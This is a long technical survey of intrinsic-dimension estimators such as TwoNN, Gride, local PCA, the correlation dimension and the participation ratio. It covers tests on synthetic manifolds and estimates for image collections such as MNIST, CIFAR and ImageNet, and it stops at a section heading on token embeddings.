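In their paper the second formula lacks its minus sign, so as printed it gives a negative dimension. The probability density of μ_k is also misprinted, since differentiating C gives a factor of (μ_k^d − 1) to the power k − 2, not k − 1. Sharma and Kaplan use this version to check TwoNN, since estimates from different values of k should agree.

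The ratio r_k/r₁ still depends on the nearest neighbour, which noise disturbs most. Gride, which Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, published as a successor to TwoNN, avoids it. It can compare any two neighbours, and the usual choice is the k-th and the 2k-th. With r_2k fixed, there are 2k − 1 closer neighbours, each within r_2k/t of the centre with probability t^(−d). The ratio of the two distances exceeds t if at least k of them are that close, so

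$$P\!\left(\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k}>t\right)=\sum_{j=k}^{2k-1}\binom{2k-1}{j}\,t^{-dj}\left(1-t^{-d}\right)^{2k-1-j}.$$

For k = 1, the sum has only the term t^(−d), and Gride reduces to TwoNN. The sum equals one half when t^(−d) is one half, so the median ratio is 2^(1/d) for every k. This fits the geometry, since a ball with twice as many points has about twice the volume and so about 2^(1/d) times the radius. As k grows, the ratios cluster more closely around the median, so each point gives more information about d. For k above 1, the maximum-likelihood estimate of d has no closed formula and must be found numerically.

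Raising k increases the scale without discarding any data. Denti and colleagues compare this with subsampling, using 5,000 points along a spiral with noise added to all three coordinates. The spiral is one-dimensional, but TwoNN gives 2.99. Keeping only five of the points brings the estimate to a reasonable value, but with a very wide confidence interval. Gride, using neighbours as far out as the 750th and 1,500th, also avoids the effect of the noise and keeps a narrow interval, but it requires the density to be constant out to the 1,500th neighbour.

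At constant density, the distance to the k-th neighbour grows as k^(1/d), so raising k changes the scale very little in high dimensions. Going from k = 1 to k = 32 multiplies the distance by 5.7 in two dimensions, by 1.19 in twenty and by 1.035 in a hundred. For their language-model measurements, Schulte and Rügamer average six versions of Gride, which range from comparing the second neighbour with the first to comparing the 64th with the 32nd. If d is large, these versions cover only a narrow range of distances, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the estimate would hold at other scales.

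### Local PCA

One can also fit a flat space to each neighbourhood instead of using distances. A smooth manifold is nearly flat close up, so a small patch of it varies mainly along d directions. Local PCA applies PCA to the k nearest neighbours of a point and counts the directions with large variance.

According to *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation of Submanifolds in Rd*, the drawbacks of this method are that the user must choose the size of the region and decide which variances count as large. Binnie and colleagues list several rules for the second choice. Some compare each variance with the largest one, or look for a sharp drop between one variance and the next. Others keep enough directions to reach a set share of the total variance. Still others compare the variances with those of data shuffled so that each coordinate keeps its spread but loses its relation to the others.

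The choices of patch size and variance threshold interact. If a patch covers a piece of a curve with radius of curvature R, extending R/2 to either side of a point, the variance across the curve is about a sixtieth of the variance along it. A threshold of 95 per cent of the variance then gives one dimension, and a threshold of 99 per cent gives two. In a smaller patch both thresholds would give one, because the share of the variance across the curve shrinks with the square of the patch's size. But if the data are noisy, the noise will dominate in a small enough patch.

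Local PCA needs a nearly flat patch with more than d points in it, but the density doesn't have to be constant. Twenty points span at most 19 directions, so a patch of 20 can't give an estimate above 19. At high d, local PCA therefore needs much larger neighbourhoods than TwoNN.

### Correlation dimension

Grassberger and Procaccia developed the correlation dimension in 1983 to study chaotic systems, whose trajectories settle onto sets that may have a fractional dimension. It uses the share of all pairs of points that lie within distance r of each other. For small r this share grows as r^d, so d is the slope of its logarithm plotted against log r.

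The density may vary from place to place, because that changes only the height of the line. Dense regions do, however, contribute most of the pairs. The user sets the scale by choosing the range of r over which to fit the slope, and the estimate can depend heavily on that choice. For a video of a rotating hand, Levina and Bickel found two straight stretches in the plot, with slopes of 19.7 and 3.9.

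The method also needs many points. In ten dimensions, reducing r by a factor of ten leaves one pair in ten billion, and it takes about 140,000 points to form that many pairs. *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data* (Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo, 2019) extends the correlation integral to samples too sparse for the ordinary version by using properties of the manifold's tangent space, the flat space that touches it at a point.

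### Persistent-homology dimension

Persistent homology tracks the shape of a set of points while a ball grows around each one. The balls start out separate, then touch and merge into larger pieces until only one piece remains. The simplest version records only the ball sizes at which pieces merge. These correspond to the lengths of the links in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the points.

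The total length of this tree grows with the number of points n at a rate that depends on d. On a d-dimensional manifold, the typical link has a length proportional to n^(−1/d), and there are n − 1 links, so the total grows as n^(1−1/d). To estimate d, one computes the tree's length for random subsets of different sizes and plots the logarithm of the length against log n. If the slope is m, then d = 1/(1 − m). On a curve m is 0, because extra points only divide the same length into shorter links. On a sheet m is 1/2, so four times as many points give a tree twice as long.

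Variations in density affect only the constant in front of the power of n, so the density need not be uniform. The scale is the distance between neighbours in the subsets, so the fit combines a range of scales. Binnie and colleagues point out that the final step becomes unstable when d is large. At d = 20 the slope is 0.95, and an error of 0.01 in either direction changes the estimate to 25 or 17.

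### Estimators built on trained models

Some researchers train a neural network on the data and infer the dimension from the network. Binnie and colleagues mention such methods but leave them out of their comparison.

One approach uses models that compute a probability density, such as normalising flows, which turn a simple distribution into that of the data through a series of reversible steps. If the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold in a space with D coordinates, adding Gaussian noise of width σ to every coordinate spreads the probability over a distance of about σ in each of the D − d directions perpendicular to the manifold. The density at a point on the manifold is then proportional to σ^(−(D−d)). A curve in three-dimensional space has two perpendicular directions, so halving σ quadruples the density. Evaluating the density at several noise levels gives the slope of log density against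 log σ, which is −(D − d), and adding D to this slope gives d.

This subtraction can magnify errors. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has D = 3,072. If d is 30, the slope is −3,042, and a 1 per cent error in the slope changes the estimate by about 30, which is as large as d.

Diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, can also be used to estimate d. A well-trained model moves a slightly noisy point in the direction in which the density rises fastest, which near the manifold is straight back towards it. If one adds noise to the same data point many times, the directions in which the model moves the noisy copies together span the D − d dimensions perpendicular to the manifold. Counting these dimensions and subtracting from D gives d, though one needs a cut-off for which directions to count, as in PCA.

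In both approaches, σ is the scale at which the dimension is measured. It must be larger than the noise already in the data and small compared with the scale at which the manifold bends. Neither approach needs the neighbours of a point to be close, because the trained model interpolates between the data points. However, unlike the nearest-neighbour methods, both approaches assume that the model has learned the distribution accurately at every noise level used.

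### The participation ratio

The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², equals the linear dimension when the data vary equally in every direction they occupy. Unequal variances lower it, so variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2. Adding a direction with tiny variance hardly changes the ratio, but raises a strict count of directions by one. The ratio needs no cut-off, which is one reason it is popular in neuroscience and machine learning. It measures dimension at the scale of the entire dataset and doesn't assume that the data lie on a manifold.

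It does depend strongly on sample size. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, trace this to an error in how researchers usually compute it, and they correct it. Let K_ij be the inner product of the activation vectors for inputs i and j, after subtracting the mean activation. The inner product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and it is a measure of how similar the two vectors are. For P inputs, the participation ratio equals

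$$\gamma=\frac{\left(\frac1P\sum_i K_{ii}\right)^2}{\frac1{P^2}\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}.$$

The denominator of the participation ratio should be the typical squared similarity K_ij² of two different inputs, but the sum also includes each input paired with itself, and those terms are far larger. Consider P points from a round Gaussian cloud in D dimensions, with variance 1 in each direction. K_ii is about D, and K_ij² for two different points is about D on average. The denominator is then about D + D²/P instead of D, and the participation ratio is about PD/(P + D). For a thousand points from a thousand-dimensional cloud, that is 500. Leaving out the self-pairs gives the correct value of 1,000.

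Chun and colleagues average only over distinct inputs. They also average only over distinct neurons, because an experiment on a brain usually records a small part of a much larger population. A slight bias remains, since a ratio of two unbiased estimates is not generally unbiased. If the recordings are noisy, they take two recordings of the same inputs and multiply values from one by values from the other, so that the independent noise averages out.

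They also have a local version, which weights points near a chosen point more heavily than the rest. It is a form of local PCA without a cut-off, and its estimate approaches 1 instead of 2 on a small enough patch of a circle.

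## Tests on data whose dimension is known

Real samples never quite meet the estimators' assumptions, so researchers test the estimators on points generated from shapes of known dimension.

Sharma and Kaplan sampled points from cubes and tori (products of circles) of dimension 2 to 128. TwoNN was quite reliable up to a dimension of about 20. On larger cubes, both TwoNN and the MLE underestimated the dimension, which Sharma and Kaplan attribute to the sharp edges and corners. The tori have no edges, and estimates for them stayed reasonably accurate even near dimension 100. The errors on tori were often overestimates, probably because the circles curve. Adding points did not always move an estimate in one direction, so the true dimension can't simply be extrapolated from a trend with sample size.

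Schulte and Rügamer drew 20 samples of 5,000 points from solid balls of each dimension. TwoNN and the MLE both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew sharply as the dimension rose. Changing the number of neighbours in the MLE did not remove the error. For a ball of dimension 50, the ambient dimension hardly affected the estimates, as expected if the ball is placed flat in a larger space, which leaves all distances unchanged.

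Other estimators avoid this shortfall on some shapes. ESS compares the angles between neighbours with those expected in a ball of each dimension. DANCo compares both angles and distances with those in samples from spheres. *A Novel Approach for Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2025) lists their results on a standard collection of test manifolds, four of which appear here.

| Test shape | True d | MLE | ESS | DANCo |
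|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 70 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| Gaussian cloud | 20 | 16.2 | 19.8 | 12.1 |
| Curved manifold in 72 dimensions | 12 | 14.2 | 19.5 | 12.0 |
| Curved manifold, unevenly sampled | 10 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

ESS is almost perfect on the cube and the Gaussian cloud but far too high on the first curved manifold. DANCo gets that manifold right but gives 12 for the 20-dimensional cloud. Someone with real data does not know which of the datasets in the table theirs resembles.

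### Why distances fail in high dimensions

Suppose we scatter 10,000 points over a unit cube and divide it into 10,000 equal cells, so that each cell holds one point on average. The side of a cell is 0.1 in four dimensions, but in fifty it is 0.83, which is most of the cube's width.

The straight-line distances show the same problem. In four dimensions a typical point's nearest neighbour is about 0.07 away, less than a tenth of the average distance between two random points. In fifty dimensions the nearest neighbour is about 1.9 away, and the average distance is 2.9. A ball around the point that reaches this neighbour then extends well outside the cube, which lowers the estimate.

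Almost every point in a high-dimensional cube is near a face. In a unit cube, the share of the volume within 0.05 of a face is 34 per cent in four dimensions and more than 99 per cent in fifty. Binnie and colleagues warn that this depends on the shape and is not a general law of high dimensions. In the product of a (d − 1)-dimensional sphere and an interval, the share of points near the boundary is the same for every d.

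They also tested a shape on which the usual bias reverses. SO(4), the set of all rotations of four-dimensional space, has dimension 6, and each rotation is a matrix of 16 numbers. They sampled 2,500 points from it and 2,500 from a six-dimensional sphere. As they increased the number of neighbours, the MLE settled below 6 for the sphere and above 6 for the rotations.

Some estimators correct their own bias by measuring how far they fall short on samples of known dimension and adding the difference back. This helps only if they fall short by a similar amount on the data being studied. The correlation dimension, for example, is already accurate on sets of rotations, so the usual upward correction would make the estimate less accurate.

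### How many points are enough

The correlation dimension requires pairs of points that are close together, which sets a simple limit on what it can measure. If the share of pairs within distance ε falls as (ε/L)^d, where L is the diameter of the set, N points leave at least one such pair only if d is below roughly

$$\frac{2\log N}{\log (L/\varepsilon)}.$$

With 10,000 points and ε equal to a tenth of the diameter, the formula gives a limit of 8 on the dimension. With a million points the limit is 12, and a dimension of 50 would take about 10^25 points. Binnie and colleagues object that the calculation assumes the power law holds all the way up to the diameter, which it generally doesn't. The formula is therefore best used as a guide to how many points are needed to see a manifold at a small scale. An estimator can return a dimension above the limit, but only by relying on distances that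 are not small.

A second limit comes from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Any N points can be mapped into a Euclidean space of about 8 ln N/ε² dimensions without changing any distance by more than a fraction ε. For 10,000 points and ε = 1/2, that is about 295 dimensions. So distances among 10,000 points, if known only to within 50%, are not enough to distinguish a manifold of dimension 4,000 from one of dimension 300.

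Some methods have their own limit on how high a dimension they can estimate. Binnie and colleagues calculate that WODCap, which compares overlapping balls, needs about 19 neighbours to return the right value for dimension 2, 528 for dimension 20 and 2.6 × 10^14 for dimension 200.

On test manifolds of dimension below 6, Binnie and colleagues often got accurate values from TwoNN, Gride and the persistent-homology method with only 625 or 1,250 points. The MLE and local PCA needed 2,500 to 5,000 points for similar accuracy. On the harder shapes, most estimators would have needed far more than 5,000.

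### Scale, neighbours and noise

A manifold can be much thinner in some directions than in others. For example, a square sheet might have sides of length 1 and a thickness of 0.01. With 1,000 sampled points, neighbours are about 0.03 apart, too far apart to reveal the thickness, so an estimator gives a dimension of about 2. With ten million points, neighbours are about 0.001 apart and the estimate is about 3. Both values are right at their own scale. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that real data may also have thin directions that only very large networks can resolve. *HomID* (2025) is a benchmark built around this unevenness, and describes it as a failure mode that earlier tests had largely missed.

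Noise has the opposite effect, which grows with the number of coordinates it affects. Independent noise of standard deviation σ in m extra directions separates two neighbouring points by about σ√(2m). A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so noise of standard deviation 0.01 in each value is enough alone to separate two photographs of the same scene by about 0.78.

In *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network, which updates its own activity over time, to respond in the direction of a stimulus. The activity of its 256 units followed a cone-shaped surface described by two quantities, the time since the trial began and the angle of the response. TwoNN estimated the dimension as 7.03. After they thinned out the points so that the distances between neighbours were larger than the noise,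 the estimate was 2.05. Without knowing the two quantities, they would have had little reason to prefer one estimate over the other.

Local PCA depends even more on the user's choices. Binnie and colleagues applied eight rules for counting large variances to the same 5,000 points from a 70-dimensional cube, using 80 neighbours per point. The estimates ranged from 1.0 to 55.2, and from 11.1 to 23.3 on the 12-dimensional curved manifold in the table above. Local PCA gave the correct dimension almost every time with the best settings, but finding those settings required knowing the true dimension.

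### The universal nearest-neighbour estimator

Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, propose a new way to average the ratios μ that TwoNN uses. For each point they compute −log log μ. On a large enough sample, the average of this quantity approaches log d + γ, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, so

$$\hat d=\exp\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(-\log\log\mu_i\right)-\gamma\right).$$

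The five ratios from the worked example in the previous section give 3.4 here, compared with 4.6 by maximum likelihood and 3.6 after the correction. The second logarithm limits the influence of points whose two neighbours are at nearly equal distances.

Ong and colleagues call the estimator universal because they prove that it converges to d as the number of samples goes to infinity, for any distribution on a smooth manifold whose density stays between two positive bounds. The MLE also has this property but does considerably worse on their tests, so universality can't explain the new method's greater accuracy.

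Much of the accuracy comes from a correction for sample size. With 1,000 points from a Gaussian cloud of dimension up to 20, the average is close to 0.911 log d + 0.703 instead of log d + 0.577, so the uncorrected formula would give about 17 for a 20-dimensional cloud. Ong and colleagues fit the two constants on Gaussian clouds for each sample size, then invert the relation. Their printed formula applies the constants the wrong way round, and with the theoretical values it would give more than three times the true dimension. The constants also depend on the range of dimensions used in the fit, which was 1 to 20 for the benchmark and 10 to 40 for most of the real datasets, so the user needs a rough idea of d beforehand.

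The benchmark has 24 manifolds, with dimensions from 1 to 70. This table gives the average error as a percentage of the true dimension.

| Estimator | 625 points | 2,500 points | 5,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal estimator | 13.0 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| TwoNN | 13.5 | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| Gride | 13.9 | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| Persistent homology | 18.9 | 12.5 | 10.7 |
| MLE | 22.3 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| ESS | 23.3 | 17.2 | 14.9 |
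| DANCo | 27.2 | 12.6 | 17.0 |
| Local PCA | 32.3 | 23.1 | 18.4 |

The new estimator beats TwoNN by about one percentage point, even though the settings of the other methods were tuned on the benchmark. Rounding its estimates to whole numbers lowers its error at 5,000 points to 5.5 per cent, mostly because small errors are a large percentage of d when d is 1 or 2. More data reduce the error only slowly, and without rounding it still averages 6.4 per cent at 500,000 points.

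Its advantage is larger on spheres of dimension 10 to 40, where it recovered the true dimension from 2,500 points, while TwoNN, Gride and the MLE became less accurate as the dimension rose. Spheres favour the method, though, because its constants come from Gaussian clouds, which lie close to a sphere in high dimensions.

The comparison under noise is harder to interpret. For a clean six-dimensional sphere in 11 dimensions, TwoNN gave 5.85 and the new estimator 6.10. With noise of 0.01 in every coordinate, TwoNN reportedly rose to 8.58, while the new estimator gave 6.16. But if the sphere's radius is 1, its 2,500 points lie about 0.37 from their nearest neighbours, so noise of 0.01 should hardly affect either method, particularly as both use the same two distances. Ong and colleagues took the TwoNN figures from Binnie and colleagues, and the two groups may have defined the noise level differently.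 With noise of 0.1, the new estimator gave 8.48.

They also tested the new estimator on images. One dataset has 698 pictures of a sculpted face in varying pose and lighting, and its accepted dimension is 3. All the estimates moved towards 3 as the sample grew, and the new estimator came closest. On MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits with no known dimension, the new estimator gave higher values than TwoNN and Gride for every digit they tried.

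To test which estimate was right, Ong and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that squeeze each image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. A layer as wide as the TwoNN estimate gave about a fifth more reconstruction error than one as wide as the new estimate, and widening the layer beyond the new estimate did not help. They regard this as strong evidence for the new estimate. The result does suggest that the TwoNN values are too small for good compression, but a layer may need to be wider than the intrinsic dimension. For example, a closed loop has dimension 1, but a continuous network can't pass it through a single unit without mapping different points to the same value. The test therefore does not settle the dimension of the digits.

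### Estimating high dimensions from few points

The full correlation integral (FCI) of Erba and colleagues centres the data, rescales every point to length 1, and fits the whole curve of how many pairs lie within each distance, so every pair contributes to the fit and the method doesn't rely on small distances. In high dimensions two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so most pairs are about √2 apart, and the spread around that value narrows as the dimension d grows. According to Fadanni and colleagues, about 20 points are enough to recover a dimension of about 200.

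FCI relies on the strong assumption that the points form a round cloud in a flat space. On a Swiss roll, a sheet rolled up in three dimensions, it gives 2.73 instead of 2. Erba and colleagues found that the method tolerates some departures from roundness, and it even worked on points drawn from the corners of a cube. There it returned the number of directions along which the corners spread. That number is closer to a linear dimension than to the pointwise dimension, which is 0 because the corners are a finite set.

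Fadanni and colleagues apply FCI to neighbourhoods of many sizes around randomly chosen points. They discard neighbourhoods where the fit is poor or where the centre of mass lies too far from every data point, which is a sign of curvature. They then take the most common of the remaining estimates as the dimension. This gives 2.04 for the Swiss roll and 2.35 for the recurrent network, for which TwoNN gave 7.03 before thinning.

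They also used a harder test by Altan and colleagues, who built artificial recordings from the firing rates of neurons in a macaque's motor cortex. These data have a chosen dimension between 3 and 40 and an ambient dimension of 96. In one version the embedding is linear, and in the other an exponential function distorts each coordinate. Most methods fail on the nonlinear version above about dimension 10. The local FCI did about as well as the best linear method on the linear version and better than the other methods on the nonlinear one.

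The method is still limited in high dimensions. In fifty dimensions, even a neighbourhood with few points is wide, so the method works only where the manifold is nearly flat over that width. Unlike TwoNN, it has a check that can show when this condition fails.

### Generated images and other kinds of data

Spheres and cubes look nothing like photographs, so in 2021 Pope and colleagues tested estimators on pictures from an image generator with a chosen number of inputs. That number is only an upper limit on the dimension of the pictures, because a smooth generator can't produce a set with more dimensions than it has inputs, but it can produce one with fewer if some inputs barely alter the picture. Koulakis and Seibold control the images more directly by extending dSprites and the COIL-20 turntable photographs with further transformations. Because they choose how position, size, rotation and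 viewpoint vary, they can work out the geometry of the resulting manifold much more accurately than that of an ordinary image collection.

Knowing the number of inputs also helps in checking what a network has learned. Göbel, Ebelt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Physics*, studied networks that simulate a physical system with two adjustable constants. They treated each network's weights as a data point and compressed the points with several models. The MLE estimated a dimension of 2.01 for the representation in their own model, 3.68 for an autoencoder and 4.88 for a variational autoencoder. Their model had an advantage because it was trained to match its representation of the weights to a representation of the two constants. The others had only the weights to represent, and these also differ for reasons unrelated to the physics.

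*Why We Need New Benchmarks for Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Tempczyk, Filipiak and colleagues, 2026) presents the broadest test so far. It targets estimators built on trained networks, whose designs often suit one kind of data, such as images or audio. The benchmark converts the same manifold into several kinds of data while preserving its structure, so the correct dimension stays the same. It also applies transformations that change the dimension by a known amount. This can reveal errors even on a dataset of unknown dimension, because the estimate should change by the same amount. Tempczyk and colleagues found that accuracy on simple manifolds did not carry over from one kind of data to another, and that the best current methods failed on the harder tests.

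*Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* attributes failures in high dimensions to methods that confuse directions along the manifold with noisy directions away from it. It proposes separating the two kinds of direction by how sharply the data's density curves along each one.

No collection of test shapes can establish that an estimator will work on natural data. Binnie and colleagues note that every manifold in the standard collection is a smoothly deformed sphere or cube, and they found that tuning an estimator to these shapes often overfitted it. Photographs may lie on a union of manifolds with different dimensions, some of which are thin in many directions. An estimator could score well on all 24 test manifolds and still be badly wrong about such a set, and nobody would notice the error because the true dimension is unknown.

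## Measurements on natural images and text

For real photographs, researchers can only compare estimates with one another and check how known changes to the images affect the estimates.

### Estimates for image collections

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applies the pooled MLE to seven image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN house numbers and CelebA faces, and the other four contain photographs of everyday objects and scenes. An image has 784 values in MNIST, 3,072 in the two CIFAR datasets and 150,528 in ImageNet. The table gives the estimates for different numbers of neighbours k. The last column shows the range of the four estimates after dividing each by (k − 2)/(k − 1).

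| Collection | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | Range after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14–15 |
| SVHN | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 | 18–20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 | 22–25 |
| CelebA | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 | 18–27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 | 26–28 |
| MS-COCO | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 | 38–44 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 | 45–52 |

All the estimates are far below the number of stored values. The highest one for ImageNet, 43, is about 3,500 times smaller than 150,528.

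The estimates also roughly double between 3 and 20 neighbours, and most of this increase probably comes from a misapplied correction rather than an effect of scale. Levina and Bickel's small-sample correction, which divides by k − 2 instead of k − 1, is meant for a plain average of single-point estimates. A pooled estimate doesn't need it, and applying it anyway multiplies the result by (k − 2)/(k − 1), which is 0.5 at k = 3 and 0.95 at k = 20. The formula Pope and colleagues print lacks this factor, but their numbers follow it closely. For example, they got 1.1 at k = 3 and 2.0 at k = 10 for pictures from an image generator with only two free inputs.

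With the factor removed, most estimates barely depend on k. The ImageNet estimate falls from 52 to 45 as k grows, as one would expect if larger neighbourhoods reach the edges of the data. The order of the collections is the same for every k, as Pope and colleagues say, except that CelebA moves from below CIFAR-100 to above it.

### How far other methods disagree

Pope and colleagues preferred the MLE because it came closest to the expected dimension on generated images with ten free inputs. They also tried three other methods on four of the datasets, including GeoMLE and a graph method. GeoMLE fits a curve to the way the MLE changes with neighbourhood size. The graph method links each image to its neighbours, measures distances along the links, and compares them with distances on spheres of different dimensions.

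| Collection | MLE (k = 5) | GeoMLE | TwoNN | Graph distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 | 25 | 15 | 7 |
| SVHN | 14 | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | 93 | 9 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21 | 96 | 11 | 7 |

For CIFAR-10 the highest estimate is almost 14 times the lowest. The methods also disagree on which dataset has the higher dimension, since TwoNN ranks the handwritten digits above the photographs. Scale explains part of the disagreement, because graph distances span the whole collection and tend to miss fine variation. But TwoNN uses the smallest distances and still gives a low value for the photographs. Near-duplicate images are one possible cause, because they make the distance to the nearest neighbour tiny and the ratio μ large, which lowers the estimate.

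More recent estimates haven't narrowed the range much. Ong and colleagues estimated the dimension of each MNIST digit separately with four nearest-neighbour methods and got values between 13 and 31. Their own estimator gave higher values than TwoNN and Gride for CIFAR-100 as well. The methods agreed better on Isolet, a set of recordings of spoken letters, where the estimates fell to between 10 and 12 as the sample grew. According to *Fast k-means Seeding Under The Manifold Hypothesis*, the k-means exponent ε is about 0.1 to 0.2 on large real datasets, which corresponds to a dimension of 10 to 20 at a much coarser scale.

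Diffusion models and density models can give very different values again, because their estimates depend on the noise width the user chooses. Suppose a set of images varies over a width of 1 in 20 directions and 0.05 in another 50. Among 50,000 such images, nearest neighbours are at least 0.7 apart, but the 50 thin directions together separate two images by only about 0.14. A nearest-neighbour method would therefore find about 20 dimensions, while a model that had learned the density accurately would find about 70 with noise of width 0.005.

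Reducing the noise is useful only up to a point. Image files usually store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so estimates made with noise much narrower than one level would reflect only the rounding. A gap between two estimates can also come from the trained model, because such models can give inconsistent estimates for the same manifold, as Tempczyk and colleagues point out. One can't tell from the size of the gap alone whether thin directions or a badly fitted model caused it.

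### What an estimate of about 20 rules out

Pope and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 images in a chosen number of directions, so the altered images have an intrinsic dimension of at least that number. The estimate at k = 5 was 21 for the original images, 27.6 with noise in 256 directions, and 196.6 with noise in 2,560 directions.

The same method gives an estimate about nine times as high for images that do spread out in thousands of directions. This is good evidence that natural photographs don't, and that their dimension is far below their pixel count. But the estimates can't establish a collection's true dimension. CIFAR-10's could still be in the hundreds, since a collection with at least 256 dimensions gives an estimate of only 28.

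### Whether a lower dimension makes learning easier

Pope and colleagues also tested whether networks need fewer examples when d is lower. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish basenjis from beagles in generated images. When they raised the number of free inputs to the generator from 16 to 128 at a fixed image size, the network needed more training images to reach the same test error. The number needed hardly changed when they kept 128 inputs and varied the image width from 16 to 256 pixels. Their resizing only copied or dropped pixels, so it changed the ambient dimension without adding any variation.

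They could not set the dimension of real images, so they trained the network on pairs of classes from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Datasets with a higher estimated dimension mostly needed more examples, but some of the curves crossed when there were few training images, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer in difficulty than their estimates suggest.

Adding noise to CIFAR-10 images raised both the estimated dimension and the number of examples needed. Scaling, shifting, rotating and shearing pictures of letters did the same, and with all four transformations the estimate at k = 5 rose from 3.2 to 9.4. These changes also make the task harder in other ways, because noise hides the object and tilted letters are easier to confuse. The generated dogs are a cleaner test, but adding free inputs increases the variation within each breed as well as the dimension.

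### Natural and medical images

Two datasets with the same estimated dimension can differ greatly in how hard they are to learn. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, compared seven radiology datasets, such as chest X-rays and breast MRI scans, with MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They trained six networks on binary classification tasks with 500 to 1,750 images, and estimated the intrinsic dimension d with the MLE and 20 neighbours. Test loss rose with d in both groups, but much more steeply for the medical images. At a similar d and the same number of training images, the networks also did much worse on the medical images.

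Konz and Mazurowski suggest that the cause is label sharpness, their measure of how similar two images can be and still have different labels. They take 1,000 images from a collection, find the two most similar images with different labels, and divide 1 by the distance between them. A small tumour changes a breast scan's label but few of its pixels, whereas pictures of a dog and a truck differ almost everywhere. The medical collections typically had a label sharpness about 2.5 times as high as the natural ones.

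Konz and Mazurowski's theory bounds the test loss by a constant times K·N^(−1/d). Here K is the label sharpness and N is the number of training images. The bound can explain why the loss is higher for medical images at the same d. It doesn't obviously explain why the loss also rises more steeply with d, because they compare the logarithm of the loss, and multiplying the loss by 2.5 adds about 0.9 to its logarithm at every d. They accept that other factors could contribute.

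### Images as a union of manifolds

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that an image dataset is a union of separate manifolds, roughly one per class, with different dimensions. One can gradually deform any handwritten 2 into any other 2, but deforming a 2 into an 8 would produce intermediate shapes that are neither.

They used image generators to test whether the data lies in separate pieces. A generator is a continuous function that turns random vectors into images. If the vectors come from one connected region, the images also form a connected set, so a single generator can't produce separate groups of images without also producing images in between. They trained one generator on a whole collection, then a separate one on each class, with the same total computation as the single generator. They scored the results with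 the FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better.

| Collection | One generator | One per class | One per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| SVHN | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

The random groups control for the fact that several generators have more parameters than one. Splitting by class improved the scores on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, while splitting at random made them worse. On SVHN the random split did best, although the split by class did best when Brown and colleagues repeated the test with another type of generator. They attribute the bad result on CIFAR-100 to the dataset having only 500 images per class. Separate generators would probably also help if regions with few data points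 connected the classes, so the test is better evidence that the regions between classes are sparse than that they are empty.

Brown and colleagues then applied the MLE to each class separately. The estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN. To check that this was not sampling error, they re-estimated each class from 11 random subsets, usually of 1,000 images. The estimates differed much less between subsets of one class than between classes. This check would not detect a bias that differs between classes, which could arise if some classes lie on more strongly curved manifolds.

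They also show that a single estimate can be misleading. They used a generator to make 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers with all 120 inputs free to vary, and another 64,000 with only one input free. The estimated dimension was 22 for the first set, 3 for the second and 5 for the two combined. The pooled formula gives a similar value, 2/(1/22 + 1/3) ≈ 5.3. Half the images therefore came from a set whose estimated dimension was more than four times the combined estimate. An estimate for the whole of ImageNet similarly averages over a thousand classes, and is weighted towards those with the lowest dimension.

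In CIFAR-100, classes with a higher estimated dimension were slightly harder to recognise. The correlation between a class's dimension and its accuracy was between −0.24 and −0.27 for three networks, so dimension accounts for about 6 to 8 per cent of the variance in accuracy between classes. Giving high-dimensional classes more weight in training raised overall accuracy from 61.4 to 61.8 per cent.

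### Why text has no distances of its own

One can measure the distance between two photographs by subtracting their pixel values, without using any model. Sentences have no comparable distance, because words are discrete and a word's position in a vocabulary list has nothing to do with its meaning. Counting the edits needed to turn one sentence into another would put "the treaty was signed" close to "the treaty was not signed" and far from a paraphrase. Researchers therefore usually measure distances between the vectors that a language model assigns to text, so the resulting estimate of intrinsic dimension depends on the model as well as the language.

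The simplest of these vectors are the token embeddings. A language model learns one vector for each token in its vocabulary and looks up these vectors before it takes any context into account.

### Testing token embeddings

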